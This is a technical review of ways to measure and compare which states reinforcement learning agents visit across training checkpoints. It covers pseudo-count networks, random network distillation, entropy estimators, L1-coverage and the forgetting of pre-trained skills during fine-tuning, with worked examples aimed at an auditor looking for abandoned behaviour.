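The expected square is 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4, as it should be. But in three cases out of eight the square is zero, which would imply infinitely many visits. The method therefore flips d coins at every visit, trains the network to output d averages, and takes the mean of their squares. This estimate of 1/n has variance (2/n² − 2/n³)/d, so its relative error is

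√((2 − 2/n) / d)

The error is zero for a single visit and rises with the count toward √(2/d), where d is the number of coins. Lobel and colleagues used 20 coins, which gives an error of 27% at four visits and about 32% at several hundred. Reducing the error to 10% at large counts takes 200 coins.

This noise matters when an auditor trains one network per checkpoint and compares the counts. Suppose both checkpoints visited a state the same several hundred times. With 20 coins, the two estimates will differ by a factor of about 2.5 or more one time in twenty, even if both networks have learned their averages perfectly. An apparent halving at one state is therefore weak evidence that the agent's visits changed. Averaging over the states in a region helps, as long as the network can tell those states apart.

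### Scores for unseen states

A coin-flip network tends to output values near zero for an input very different from its training data. A score near zero normally means many visits, so a completely unfamiliar state can look like the most familiar one. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its average square is 1. The trainable part learns to cancel this addition where it has data, and elsewhere the score starts at about 1. A state visited once also scores about 1, so the score cannot distinguish it from an unvisited state.

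The researchers kept the fixed random network and replaced every coin flip with a zero to see what each part contributed. States visited once could still score high, but states visited more than once scored almost nothing, so the coin flips make the score decline gradually.

The method also trains more often on states that seem rare. Without this and the fixed random network, the scores were accurate for states visited more than five times, but not for rarer ones. An auditor looking for abandoned states would work mostly with those rarer states.

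### How closely the scores matched the counts

The main test compared the coin-flip network with random network distillation and with PixelCNN, the neural density model that Ostrovski and colleagues had used for pseudo-counts. It used Visual Gridworld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares that the agent sees as an image. The program recorded the agent's position, which gave the true visit count N for every square. After 100,000 steps, Lobel and colleagues plotted each method's bonus against 1/√N, the bonus a true count would give.

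The coin-flip network's bonuses were close to the true values. PixelCNN's bonuses were on the wrong scale, and it gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Random network distillation followed the trend better than PixelCNN, but its scores were much more scattered than the coin-flip network's. Its scores also fell faster than 1/√N for heavily visited states.

The states an agent visits depend on its policy, so the researchers ran a second test in which a random policy gathered all the data. They used Taxi, a game in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. In 200,000 steps, the policy reached about 900 distinct states on a small map and 6,500 on a larger one. The coin-flip network was again the most accurate.

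In both environments, a state looks the same at every visit, so a table of images would have counted visits perfectly. The tests show that a coin-flip network can recover a count when screens repeat exactly. They do not show whether it can do so in the harder case where screens of the same place differ slightly each time.

Game scores did not always reflect these differences in accuracy. In the standard Gridworld, random network distillation gave less accurate novelty scores than the coin-flip network, but agents using either method earned about the same reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed similarly.

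### Inconsistent scores in random network distillation

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two faults in the original random network distillation method. Before training, every state is equally new, but the scores differ because the outputs of the two random networks are, by chance, further apart on some inputs than on others. After long training, the predictor matches the target so closely that its errors no longer distinguish common states from less common ones.

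A theoretical result helps explain the fault that appears late in training. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) analyses idealised, infinitely wide networks trained until they stop changing. Their expected error equals the variance of a deep ensemble, or how much many separately initialised networks disagree after training on the same data. Such networks fit every training example exactly, however often it appears, so a state visited once and a state visited a thousand times would both score zero. Random network distillation would then show only whether the data contained something like a given state. If training stops earlier, frequently visited states score lower because the predictor has trained on them more, but the size of the difference depends on when training stopped.

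Yang and colleagues replace the single target with several fixed random networks, usually ten. At each visit, the program picks one at random and trains the predictor towards its output. The predictor ends up at the average of the outputs it has received, just as a coin-flip network ends up at the average of its coins. For one output, let μ be the mean over the ten targets and B the mean of their squares. After n visits, the predictor's output f has an expected square of μ² + (B − μ²)/n. Rearranging gives a statistic whose expected value is 1/n:

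y = (f² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

Coin flips are the special case with two possible targets, +1 and −1. Then μ is 0 and B is 1, so y is f².

Unless μ is zero, the noise in y shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so y becomes a less reliable guide to the count as visits accumulate. The paper proves that the variance of y goes to zero and treats the statistic as more reliable at high counts. For example, if two targets have outputs 1 and 3, then μ = 2 and B = 5. After 100 visits, f will typically be about 0.1 away from 2. If f is 2.1, y is 0.41, which implies about two visits. If f is 1.9, y is −0.39, which doesn't match any possible count. The problem is usually smaller in practice, because random networks usually have averages nearer zero and combining many outputs reduces the noise. An auditor can avoid most of it by using (f − μ)² / (B − μ²), which also has an expected value of 1/n and gives a count of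 100 for both values of f in this example.

Yang and colleagues checked their scores on 100 randomly generated two-dimensional datasets. They measured mismatch with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before training, the mismatch with an even spread was 0.038 for random network distillation and 0.007 for the new method. After training, the mismatch with the true 1/√n pattern was 0.095 and 0.048 respectively, though the results varied widely between datasets.

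The new method's score combines √y with a distance term similar to the original one. In a separate comparison, √y alone matched the true visit pattern better than the combination did (a KL divergence of 0.040 against 0.052), so it is the better choice for an audit. However, KL divergence compares only the shapes of two distributions, so a low value does not show that the counts are on the right scale.

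### Which checkpoint to train on

As with a density model, an auditor can train a novelty network on one checkpoint's visits, freeze it, and use it to score frames from the other checkpoint. What the comparison can find depends on the training data.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 episodes from each of the two checkpoints in the fork, where A goes left half the time and B goes left in 1% of episodes. If the network trains on A's frames and scores B's, a high score marks a state that B reaches but A rarely visited. The fork has no such states, because A visited every corridor state about 500 times. With an accurate count, every frame from B would score 0.002 or less, and the auditor would find nothing unusual.

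The states B has nearly stopped visiting hardly appear in its rollouts, and a state it had abandoned completely would leave no frame to score. To find abandoned states, the auditor has to train the network on frames from the later checkpoint, B, and score frames from the earlier one, A. B visited each state on the left about 10 times and each state on the right about 990 times, so A's corridor frames would score about 0.1 on the left and about 0.001 on the right. If B had never gone left, the frames on the left would score about 1.

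The auditor can then check how often the earlier checkpoint reached the highest-scoring frames, and run restart tests from them.

Neither Lobel and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested scores for comparing checkpoints in this way. Testing this in a grid with known counts would take little compute. Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without any task reward in a grid of 50 by 50 squares divided into four rooms. They counted visits to each square over 2.5 million steps and ran separate rollouts from a checkpoint saved at 1.5 million steps. Adding rollouts from a second checkpoint would give true counts for testing the scores in both directions.

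### False alarms and false reassurance

Random changes on the screen can make a familiar place look new. In the noisy-television problem, an agent that earns a bonus for whatever it cannot predict stays in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture. Random network distillation removes one cause of this, since its target is a fixed function of the current screen. But the predictor has still never trained on a fresh pattern of static. In an audit, a flickering background could raise the scores of the earlier checkpoint's frames even though the later checkpoint visits the same rooms.

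Coin-flip networks have a related weakness. If no screen ever repeats and the network is large enough to memorise its training data, it can reproduce each frame's coin flips and so give every training frame a count of one.

To measure false alarms, the auditor can hold out some of the later checkpoint's episodes, train the novelty network on the rest, and score the held-out frames. These frames come from the same policy as the training data, so any high scores are due to noise or to states the policy seldom visits. Frames from the earlier checkpoint are interesting only if they score clearly higher than the held-out frames.

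False reassurance occurs when the network generalises too widely. Lobel and colleagues analysed linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a network counts how often each pattern of inputs appears in the data, and scores a new state by combining the patterns in that state. Suppose the inputs record which of two rooms the agent is in and whether it holds a key. The later checkpoint has visited the left room without the key, the right room without it and the right room with it, 100 times each. For the left room with the key, which it has never visited, the network adds its outputs for "left without" and "right with" and subtracts its output for "right without". The expected square of the result is 3/100, so the estimated count is 33. Nonlinear networks can distinguish more combinations, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

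The auditor can test the novelty network by deleting every frame of one known room from the later checkpoint's data, retraining the network, and scoring frames from that room. If those frames still get low novelty scores, the network would also miss a room the agent had stopped visiting.

All networks in a comparison should get the same number of updates and frames. Repeating the training from several random initializations shows how much of the difference between networks is due to chance. Many training programs discard old experience to save space. Lobel and colleagues found that this made frequently visited states look new again, and in Montezuma's Revenge they kept up to 20 million entries to limit the problem. An audit has a fixed set of rollouts, so it can keep all of them.

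### Coin flips on language-model representations

For a language model, the state is usually the text so far, and long texts almost never repeat. Several recent methods therefore estimate counts by applying coin flips to the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes for a text. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses these counts for pairs of prompts and responses while training a model on people's preferences.

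In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a coin-flip network with 20 coins on a model's answers to mathematics problems and examined the highest-scoring 30% of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. Many belonged to unusual lines of reasoning, but others were computer code, its output or specialist terms. The researchers filtered out isolated high scores, as well as code in mathematics tasks, and used the remaining scores as a bonus. An auditor would have to do the same to avoid mistaking rare vocabulary for a rare method of solution.

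The bonus slightly reduced narrowing on Spider, a test of writing database queries. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 94.6% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts. This fell to 82.9% after ordinary training and 85.6% after training with the bonus. But accuracy with a single answer rose from 69.0% to 74.7% after ordinary training and 78.0% after training with the bonus.

The most direct measurements come from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. They study Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a tree of partial solutions and favours branches with few visits. Ordinary visit counting treats two wordings of the same idea as separate branches. They replaced the ordinary counts with coin-flip counts and left the models unchanged. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for one model and 2.7 for another.

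They also checked whether branches with similar counts contained similar text. Across eight partial solutions for each of 128 questions, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.36. This is hard to interpret because two unrelated methods that a model has used equally often should have the same count, so even a perfect counter would not produce a correlation of 1.

A second experiment tested whether training the coin-flip network on one branch changes its estimated visit counts for others. The researchers gave the network 16 training updates on one branch and measured its estimates for neighbouring branches. The estimates rose by 5.5% for branches that followed the same line of reasoning, as labelled by GPT-6, and fell by 3.2% for branches that followed a different one. Some evidence therefore carries over between related solutions, but the effect is small. The fall is an error, since visiting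 one branch cannot reduce the number of past visits to another.

Zhang and colleagues keep one coin-flip network throughout training, so counts logged during this kind of training would measure cumulative coverage. The model's representations also change as it trains, which can change a text's count even if the model produces that text as often as before. To compare two checkpoints, an auditor could instead pass both checkpoints' answers through one frozen language model, train a new coin-flip network on its representations of the later checkpoint's answers, and use that network to score the earlier checkpoint's answers.

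## Continuous control and the choice of coverage measure

An auditor can measure coverage in Montezuma's Revenge by counting rooms, but a simulated robot has no equivalent. Its state is a list of continuously varying numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and two visits almost never produce exactly the same list. The auditor has to decide how close two states must be to count as the same, or choose a measure that doesn't require grouping states. This choice matters because different measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

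### Grid cells in many dimensions

The simplest approach is to cut the range of each state variable into equal bins and report the share of the resulting cells the agent has visited. *DEP-RL* (2022), a study of simulated bodies driven by muscles, does this for two joints of an arm. Even with two joints, the share can't reach 100%, because the arm's geometry rules out some positions.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The standard version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that researchers often use as a test, has a state of 17 numbers. Ten bins for each number give 10¹⁷ cells, so a million samples can touch at most one cell in 10¹¹. If nearly every sample lands in its own cell, the count for any checkpoint is about the number of samples, and every checkpoint appears to cover about the same amount.

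*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps unreachable cells out of the denominator by dividing the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. In an audit, an early checkpoint's rollouts could serve as the reference. This makes the percentages meaningful, but it doesn't help when the cells are too small for any to be visited twice.

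The usual solution in continuous state spaces is to count only a few coordinates. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) describes an agent that steers a point through a U-shaped maze. The agent's state includes position and velocity, but the researchers lay their grid over position alone. They measure the final checkpoint in fresh rollouts, averaging over three evaluation seeds of 50 trajectories each, so their figure is checkpoint coverage. Because the grid omits velocity, the figure would not show that a checkpoint had stopped moving fast if it still reached every corner.

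### How cell size changes the answer

Suppose one policy walks a straight line down a hall 100 metres long, while another roams all over a single room of 20 by 20 metres. If the grid lines up with the walls, the counts are:

| Side of a cell | Cells entered by the walker | Cells entered by the roamer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 | 1 |
| 10 m | 10 | 4 |
| 5 m | 20 | 16 |
| 2 m | 50 | 100 |
| 1 m | 100 | 400 |

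The walker covers more ground than the roamer when coverage is measured with 5-metre cells, but less with 2-metre cells. Both results are valid because increasing the cell size gives more weight to how far an agent travels and less to how thoroughly it explores. An auditor should therefore report coverage at more than one cell size.

An auditor can also test whether the cells are too small by splitting one checkpoint's episodes into two halves and computing the share of cells visited in the first half but not in the second. The policy is the same in both halves, so any loss is sampling error. A loss between two checkpoints means little unless it is clearly larger than the loss between the halves.

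Game companies face the same choice when they use agents to look for bugs. In *Inspector*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022) divided the maps of two games into cubes of adjustable size and compared the cubes reached by a trained agent, a human tester and an agent acting at random. In a shooting game with a large map, the random agent stayed near its start, the human missed some places around the centre, and the trained agent covered the map thoroughly. In the second game, which has a much smaller map, even the random agent did well, so coverage there is a poor measure of skill.

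In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts measured coverage with a list of visited positions instead of a grid. Their program added a position only if it was more than 5 metres from every position already on the list. A smaller threshold would have created more points to track, while a larger one would have made the agents' rewards for new points too rare. On a map of 500 by 500 metres, they counted 25,000 points as full coverage, and 320 agents reached 90% of that in about 24 hours.

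The length of this list depends on the order in which the agents reach positions. Along a 100-metre corridor, points just over 5 metres apart make a list of 20. But if the first positions reached are 10 metres apart, at 5, 15, 25 metres and so on, every later position is too close to a listed point to be added, and the list stops at 10. Two checkpoints that both explored the whole corridor could therefore have lists whose lengths differ by a factor of two. An auditor can avoid this by building one list from all the rollouts together and assigning each visited position to the nearest point on it.

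The 90% figure is also cumulative, covering everything the agents together reached over a day of training. New episodes began at points already on the list, with a preference for rarely visited ones. A single checkpoint starting from the usual place might reach far less.

### Flattening the state space

When no small set of coordinates stands out, a program can compress the whole state. In *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kusari (2020) used t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that similar states lie close together. Kusari then laid a grid over the map and divided the number of occupied cells by the total. The result is called approximate pseudo-coverage because it has no true upper limit. Higher values are better, but 100% would not mean that the agent had visited every state.

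Kusari used the measure to compare ordinary training with a version that chose start states to fill gaps in coverage. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, choosing start states this way raised pseudo-coverage by 19.5% and reward by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs. Pseudo-coverage and reward also rose in a simulated highway, where the state lists the positions and speeds of many vehicles.

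The procedure is seriously flawed for comparing checkpoints, though, because it fits a new map to each batch of episodes and adds the newly occupied cells to the old count. t-SNE gives each batch its own layout, so the same state may appear in the top left corner of one map and the bottom right of the next, where it fills a "new" cell. The count can also never fall. An auditor who wants to use t-SNE should pool equal numbers of states from every checkpoint, fit one map to the pool, and count each checkpoint's cells on that map. Even then, t-SNE tends to spread out dense clusters, so the area on the map is a poor guide to the variety of the states.

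### Measures of spread

Some measures describe how widely the visited states spread, without dividing the state space into cells. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a grid count with two such measures. The bounding-box mean is the average side length of the smallest box that contains all the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Both take little compute in any number of dimensions, but the paper finds that extreme values, or values near the edges of the state space, can make them overstate coverage.

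The nuclear norm can overstate coverage enough to reverse a finding. If a robot's position can range from 0 to 1 and it visits the whole range evenly, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it splits its time equally between the two ends, the variance rises to 0.25. Coverage measured by the nuclear norm therefore triples, even though the robot has stopped visiting the middle of the range.

The bounding box has this fault too, because it stays the same size no matter how empty its interior becomes. *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (2020) adds that the box is too big whenever the data lie at an angle to the axes. For example, the diagonal of a square has the same bounding box as the whole square.

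### The nearest-neighbour entropy estimator

Entropy can register the empty middle. For continuous states, researchers use differential entropy, H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, where f is the density of visits around x. Nobody knows f for a trained robot, but the distances between sampled states give an estimate of it: where the agent goes often, its samples crowd together. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, trained agents to maximise this estimate:

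Ĥ = (1/N) Σᵢ ln(N Vᵢ / k) + ln k − Ψ(k)

Vᵢ = π^(p/2) Rᵢᵖ / Γ(p/2 + 1)

The terms are as follows.

- N is the number of sampled states and p the number of dimensions.
- Rᵢ is the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample, where k is a small number such as 4.
- Vᵢ is the volume of a ball with that radius. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and the formula gives the familiar πR² in two dimensions.
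- k/(N Vᵢ) estimates the density at state i, since the ball holds about k of the N samples. The sum averages the logarithm of its inverse, which is what the definition of entropy requires.
- ln k − Ψ(k) corrects a bias that comes from using so few neighbours. Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The correction is 0.577 for k = 1 and 0.130 for k = 4.

Suppose there are 1,000 states in two dimensions, each with its fourth-nearest neighbour 0.05 away. Each ball has an area of 0.00785, so N V/k is 1.96 and its logarithm is 0.67. With the correction, the entropy is about 0.80 nats. Its exponential, 2.2, is an effective area, analogous to the effective number of states in the fork.

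With independent samples, the estimate approaches the true entropy as N grows, but N may have to be very large. Rotman and Indelman (2022) note in *involve-MI* that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution adequately grows exponentially with its dimension. The estimator doesn't run out of memory as a grid does, but it can't recover detail missing from the sample.

Rollouts also break the assumption that the sampled states are independent. A robot moves only a little in one step, so a state's four nearest neighbours may be the two states before it and the two after. The estimate then depends on how fast the robot moves as well as where it goes. Keeping only every tenth or twentieth step reduces the problem.

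Exact repeats cause a different failure. If every episode starts from an identical state, the distance between copies is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds 1 to each distance before taking the logarithm, which keeps the exploration reward finite. The result is no longer an entropy, so an auditor would do better to remove the repeated start states.

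### One scale for every checkpoint

Differential entropy depends on the units. Multiplying one coordinate by c spreads the same visits over c times the length, so the density falls by a factor of c and the entropy rises by ln c. Changing a position coordinate from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 nats, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. The entropy can also be negative. For example, visits spread evenly over half a unit have an entropy of ln 0.5, or −0.69.

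Robot data mix radians, metres and speeds, so researchers usually standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Doing this separately for each checkpoint would make an audit miss changes in how widely the agent moves. Suppose a late checkpoint makes the same movements as an early one, but at half the size in all 17 dimensions. Its true entropy is lower by 17 × ln 2, or 11.8 nats, but standardising each checkpoint separately makes the two datasets identical, so their measured entropies are equal.

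In theory, any scale shared by all checkpoints preserves the differences in entropy between them, because it adds the same constant to each checkpoint's entropy. In a finite sample, stretching one coordinate can change which states are neighbours, so the choice of scale still has some effect, and the auditor should fix it before looking at the results. The sample size N should also be the same for every checkpoint, because the estimator's error depends on it.

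The same reasoning applies to images. Seo and colleagues pass each image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a short list of numbers, and measure distances between the lists. Their encoder has fixed random weights, so the distance between two given images stays the same throughout training. They found that agents learned faster this way than with encoders trained alongside the agent. An auditor should also freeze the encoder, as with the language model used for coin-flip counts.

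### A careful measurement in 2026

Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, followed nearly all of these precautions. They studied an objective that scores a policy by the best of M sampled actions, using a second network to estimate future reward. Because only the best action counts, varying the actions lowers the score less than it would with a single sample. In six of seven simulated robot tasks, policies trained with M above 1 had higher action entropy than those trained with M = 1.

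They then checked whether the robots also visited more varied states. At each evaluation they ran the current policy in 64 fresh copies of the environment, dropped any steps after an episode had ended, and kept the same number of states from every run, 50,500 per seed. They applied the nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 4. For each environment they used a single mean and standard deviation, calculated from a pool with equal contributions from every method and seed. The table gives the average entropy in nats over five seeds, with standard errors. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is a standard algorithm that rewards random actions directly.

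| Environment | SAC | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 21.8 ± 0.6 | 24.4 ± 0.3 | 24.3 ± 0.8 | 21.6 ± 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.8 ± 0.8 | −11.3 ± 6.3 | 4.8 ± 1.7 | 8.4 ± 1.0 |
| Hopper | 2.5 ± 0.4 | −1.7 ± 1.9 | 0.6 ± 1.0 | −3.5 ± 3.7 |

Nishimori and Parmas found no consistent improvement over SAC and no consistent trend with M. In Ant, the policies with M = 4 had higher action entropy than those with M = 1 but nearly 3 nats lower state entropy, so action entropy alone would have been a misleading measure of coverage.

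The HalfCheetah row shows why these numbers are hard to interpret. The gap between SAC and M = 1 is 22 nats. In 17 dimensions, a gap of that size could mean either that the M = 1 robots made every movement three to four times smaller or that a few coordinates hardly varied at all. An auditor can't determine from the entropy which movements are missing. The five runs also differed greatly from one another, with a standard error of 6.3.

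### Describing a policy by a fitted distribution

Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, compare policies with a technique from speaker recognition. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution, and a mixture of many can approximate almost any shape. The program first pools the states from all the policies and fits one mixture to the pool, typically with 64 Gaussians. It then makes a copy for each policy and shifts the centre of each Gaussian towards the states which that policy visited nearby:

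new centre = α × (average of the policy's nearby states) + (1 − α) × (old centre)

α = n / (n + r)

Here n is the number of the policy's states that belong to the Gaussian, with a state between two Gaussians counted as a fraction for each, and r is a constant that controls how much data it takes to move a centre. Joining the centres gives one long list of numbers, the policy's supervector. The distance between two policies is a weighted sum of the squared distances between their matching centres.

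The researchers tested the method on five control tasks with 3 to 24 dimensions. They trained three agents on each task, saved 100 checkpoints per agent, and recorded 200 episodes from each checkpoint. They checked whether the measured distances matched differences in reward and stayed the same with fewer episodes. Supervectors gave steadier results from small samples than either a single Gaussian or a neural network trained to recognise each policy's states, although in some tasks one to four Gaussians were steadier than 64. A grid with ten bins per dimension worked well on the small tasks but needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory on the 24-dimensional walking robot, so it could not be used there.

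Kanervisto and colleagues tracked how policies changed during training in a larger comparison of about 30,000 policies. PPO, a widely used algorithm, limits how much each update changes the policy, and its checkpoints formed thin trails in the more complicated tasks. Checkpoints from a related algorithm without that limit formed loose clouds. Behaviour changed most in the early updates, when reward was low.

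The standard distance can, however, miss abandoned regions. In the fork example, let one Gaussian cover the left corridor and another the right. Checkpoint A uses both corridors, and a later checkpoint uses only the right. All the pooled states on the left came from A, so A's average there equals the old centre and the centre does not move. The later checkpoint has no states on the left, so n and α are zero and its left centre does not move either. Both checkpoints behave alike on the right, so their right centres also match. The distance between the two policies is therefore zero, although the later one no longer uses the left corridor.

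This happens because the method moves the centres of the Gaussians but leaves their weights, the share of visits belonging to each, unchanged. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the weights could be adapted too. An auditor can compare n between checkpoints. In the fork, n would fall from half of the corridor visits to none. The fitted Gaussians then serve as cells that follow the data, and 64 of them are manageable in any number of dimensions.

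### L₁-coverage and the Mountain Car result

Entropy and cell counts both treat all parts of the state space alike. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a measure that compares a policy's visits with those of other policies. It applies to a cover, which is one policy or a group whose visits are averaged. For a cover p, L₁-coverage is

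L₁(p) = max over π of Σ d_π(x) × d_π(x) / (d_p(x) + ε d_π(x))

where d_π(x) is the probability that policy π is in situation x, a state together with an action, at a given step, and d_p(x) is the same probability for the cover. The fraction compares how often π visits x with how often the cover does. The sum averages that ratio over the places π goes, and the maximum picks the policy that the cover serves worst. Low values are good, and a value near 1 means that no policy has favourite places which the cover neglects.

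The small constant ε keeps the result finite by capping the ratio at 1/ε. It also limits the influence of states that are hard to reach. If every policy reaches x with probability below ε, x adds less than 1 to the sum.

In the fork, the policy that always goes left has the worst coverage. The table's values are for ε = 0.001 and any step in the corridors. Its last column compares only with checkpoint A instead of taking the maximum over all policies.

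| Cover | Effective states | L₁-coverage, all policies | L₁-coverage, against A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left in half of episodes | 8.7 | 2 | 1 |
| B, left in 1% of episodes | 5.2 | 91 | 24 |
| Always right | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |

Entropy hardly changes between B and the policy that always goes right, because a rarely visited corridor contributes little to it. L₁-coverage rises more than tenfold because it depends on the ratio of visits.

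Amortila and colleagues tested their measure on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a valley. The state consists of position and velocity, which they divided into 12 and 11 bins, for a total of 132 cells. The car always started near the bottom during measurement. One algorithm built a cover to lower L₁-coverage, while another, MaxEnt, built one to raise entropy. Each algorithm added one policy per round for 20 rounds, and they estimated each policy's visits from 100 rollouts of 200 steps.

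On average over 10 runs, the L₁ cover visited about twice as many cells as the MaxEnt cover, and only the L₁ cover explored both hills. The MaxEnt cover nevertheless had slightly higher entropy. Amortila and colleagues remark that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration. In a second task, swinging a pendulum, both covers reached all 64 cells and had similar entropy.

A simple example shows how the Mountain Car result can happen. Suppose one cover spreads its visits evenly over 40 cells, which gives an entropy of ln 40, or 3.69 nats. Another visits 80 cells but spends 85% of its time in 20 of them and 15% in the other 60. Its entropy is 3.58 nats, the same as visiting 36 cells equally. The second cover reaches twice as many cells but has lower entropy, because its unevenness lowers entropy more than the extra cells raise it.

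The task probably contributes to this. A car can't reach the top of a hill without a run-up through the valley, so any policy that visits the far cells also spends many steps in the near ones. A cover that leaves out the hills can spread its steps more evenly.

Conversely, methods with the same cell count can differ in entropy. In the grid worlds of *SUN* (2026), every method reached every cell, but their entropies differed substantially because some methods made most of their visits in small areas.

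### Which measure finds abandoned regions

To find what an agent has stopped doing, the auditor needs a measure that compares two checkpoints place by place, since totals can stay the same when the agent swaps one region for another. The ratio inside L₁-coverage does this, and the maximum in its definition can be taken over any set of policies. If the auditor uses only the earlier checkpoints, as in the last column of the fork table, the result measures how badly the late checkpoint covers what the agent used to do, and the largest terms in the sum identify the places it covers badly.

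This restriction also removes a source of error, because the auditor only has to run a fixed list of saved checkpoints and count. Finding the worst-served policy among all possible policies is a training problem, and the search can fail. In the Mountain Car experiment, the measured value for the uniformly random baseline varied between rounds although its true value was constant.

Counting visits still requires dividing the states into cells. For a robot, these can be bins on two or three coordinates that matter to the task, or Gaussians fitted to the pooled states. The auditor can also apply the nearest-neighbour idea across checkpoints, measuring the distance from each early-checkpoint state to the k-th nearest late-checkpoint state. These distances are then compared with those between separate batches of the late checkpoint's own episodes. Early states unusually far from the late ones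 are candidates for restart tests.

The value of ε should match the size of the sample. A sample of 100 episodes can easily miss a region that the late checkpoint enters in 1% of episodes. With ε at 0.001, a missed visit would raise the figure twentyfold in the fork, from 24 to 500. With ε at 0.05, the same miss would raise it only from about 7 to 10.

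## Fine-tuned agents in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

Engineers often train an agent's network on recorded play or on part of a task, then fine-tune it by letting the agent practise the whole task. They hope the agent will keep its old skills and add the missing ones. But in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed that an agent can lose an old skill soon after fine-tuning begins, before it has had a chance to use it. They call this forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. It is a hard case for a visitation audit because the agent loses the skill in states it is not visiting at the time.

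### Close and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into close and far. The agent meets close states in nearly every episode, and it can reach far states only by passing through close ones. For an agent new to a video game, the first level is close and the later levels are far.

Early in fine-tuning, almost all of the agent's experience comes from close states, so the updates improve its behaviour there. The updates can also damage its behaviour in far states, which depends on the same weights, and training doesn't correct this damage until the agent reaches those states again.

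A toy task called AppleRetrieval shows how the damage happens. The agent has to walk right from home to an apple, then left to bring it back. It observes a number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. The log-odds of stepping right are wo + b, where w and b are the policy's only weights. (Log-odds of −3 correspond to a probability of about 5%, and log-odds of 3 to about 95%.) The researchers first trained the agent only on the way back, so it tended to walk left when fine-tuning began.

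Each update on the way out changes w and b in the ratio −c to 1. If these updates raise the log-odds of stepping right by x on the way out, they also change the log-odds on the way back, by

x × (1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

With c = 1, the change is zero, and the agent can learn the way out without getting worse at the way back. With c = 0.1, the change is 0.98x. Teaching the agent to step right 95% of the time on the way out, instead of 5%, then makes it step right about 94% of the time on the way back, where it should go left. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent was less likely to reach it and practise the return.

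### Two forms of forgetting

In a state coverage gap, the pre-trained agent behaves well in far states but has never learned to handle close ones. For example, a robot that can pick up objects may have to open a drawer first. While learning to open the drawer, it may lose the ability to pick up objects.

In an imperfect cloning gap, the pre-trained agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert, and the expert performs well throughout. The copy's small flaws add up over an episode. An agent that avoids a fatal mistake in 99% of its decisions gets through 200 decisions only 13% of the time. The copy therefore reaches the far states much less often than the expert did, and fine-tuning on the close states damages what it had learned about the far ones.

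Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate both gaps with two states. From the close state s₀, the agent moves to the far state s₁ with probability θ and otherwise stays. In s₁ it stays with probability f, which depends on θ, and otherwise goes back. Moving to s₁ and staying there each earn 1, staying in s₀ earns r₀, and going back earns r₁. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting in s₀ is

v₀ = 10 × [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − 0.9f) + 0.9θr₁(1 − f)] / (1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ)

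Fine-tuning moves θ in whichever direction raises v₀ and stops at the first peak.

For the state coverage gap, r₀ = 0, r₁ = −1 and f = 2|θ − 0.5|. (The paper's text and figure pair the formulas for f with opposite gaps, and the figure's pairing gives the reported values.) The pre-trained policy has θ = 0, so the agent stays in s₁ if it starts there, but it also never leaves s₀. The best policy has θ = 1 and a value of 10. But as θ rises from 0, f falls and the agent begins to leave s₁ by mistake. The value peaks at 2.22 when θ is 0.11, then falls until θ reaches 0.5, so fine-tuning stops at the low peak.

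| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in s₁, starting from s₀ | 0% | 33% |
| Chance of staying in s₁ at each step | 100% | 78% |
| Value of starting in s₁ | 10 | 3.3 |

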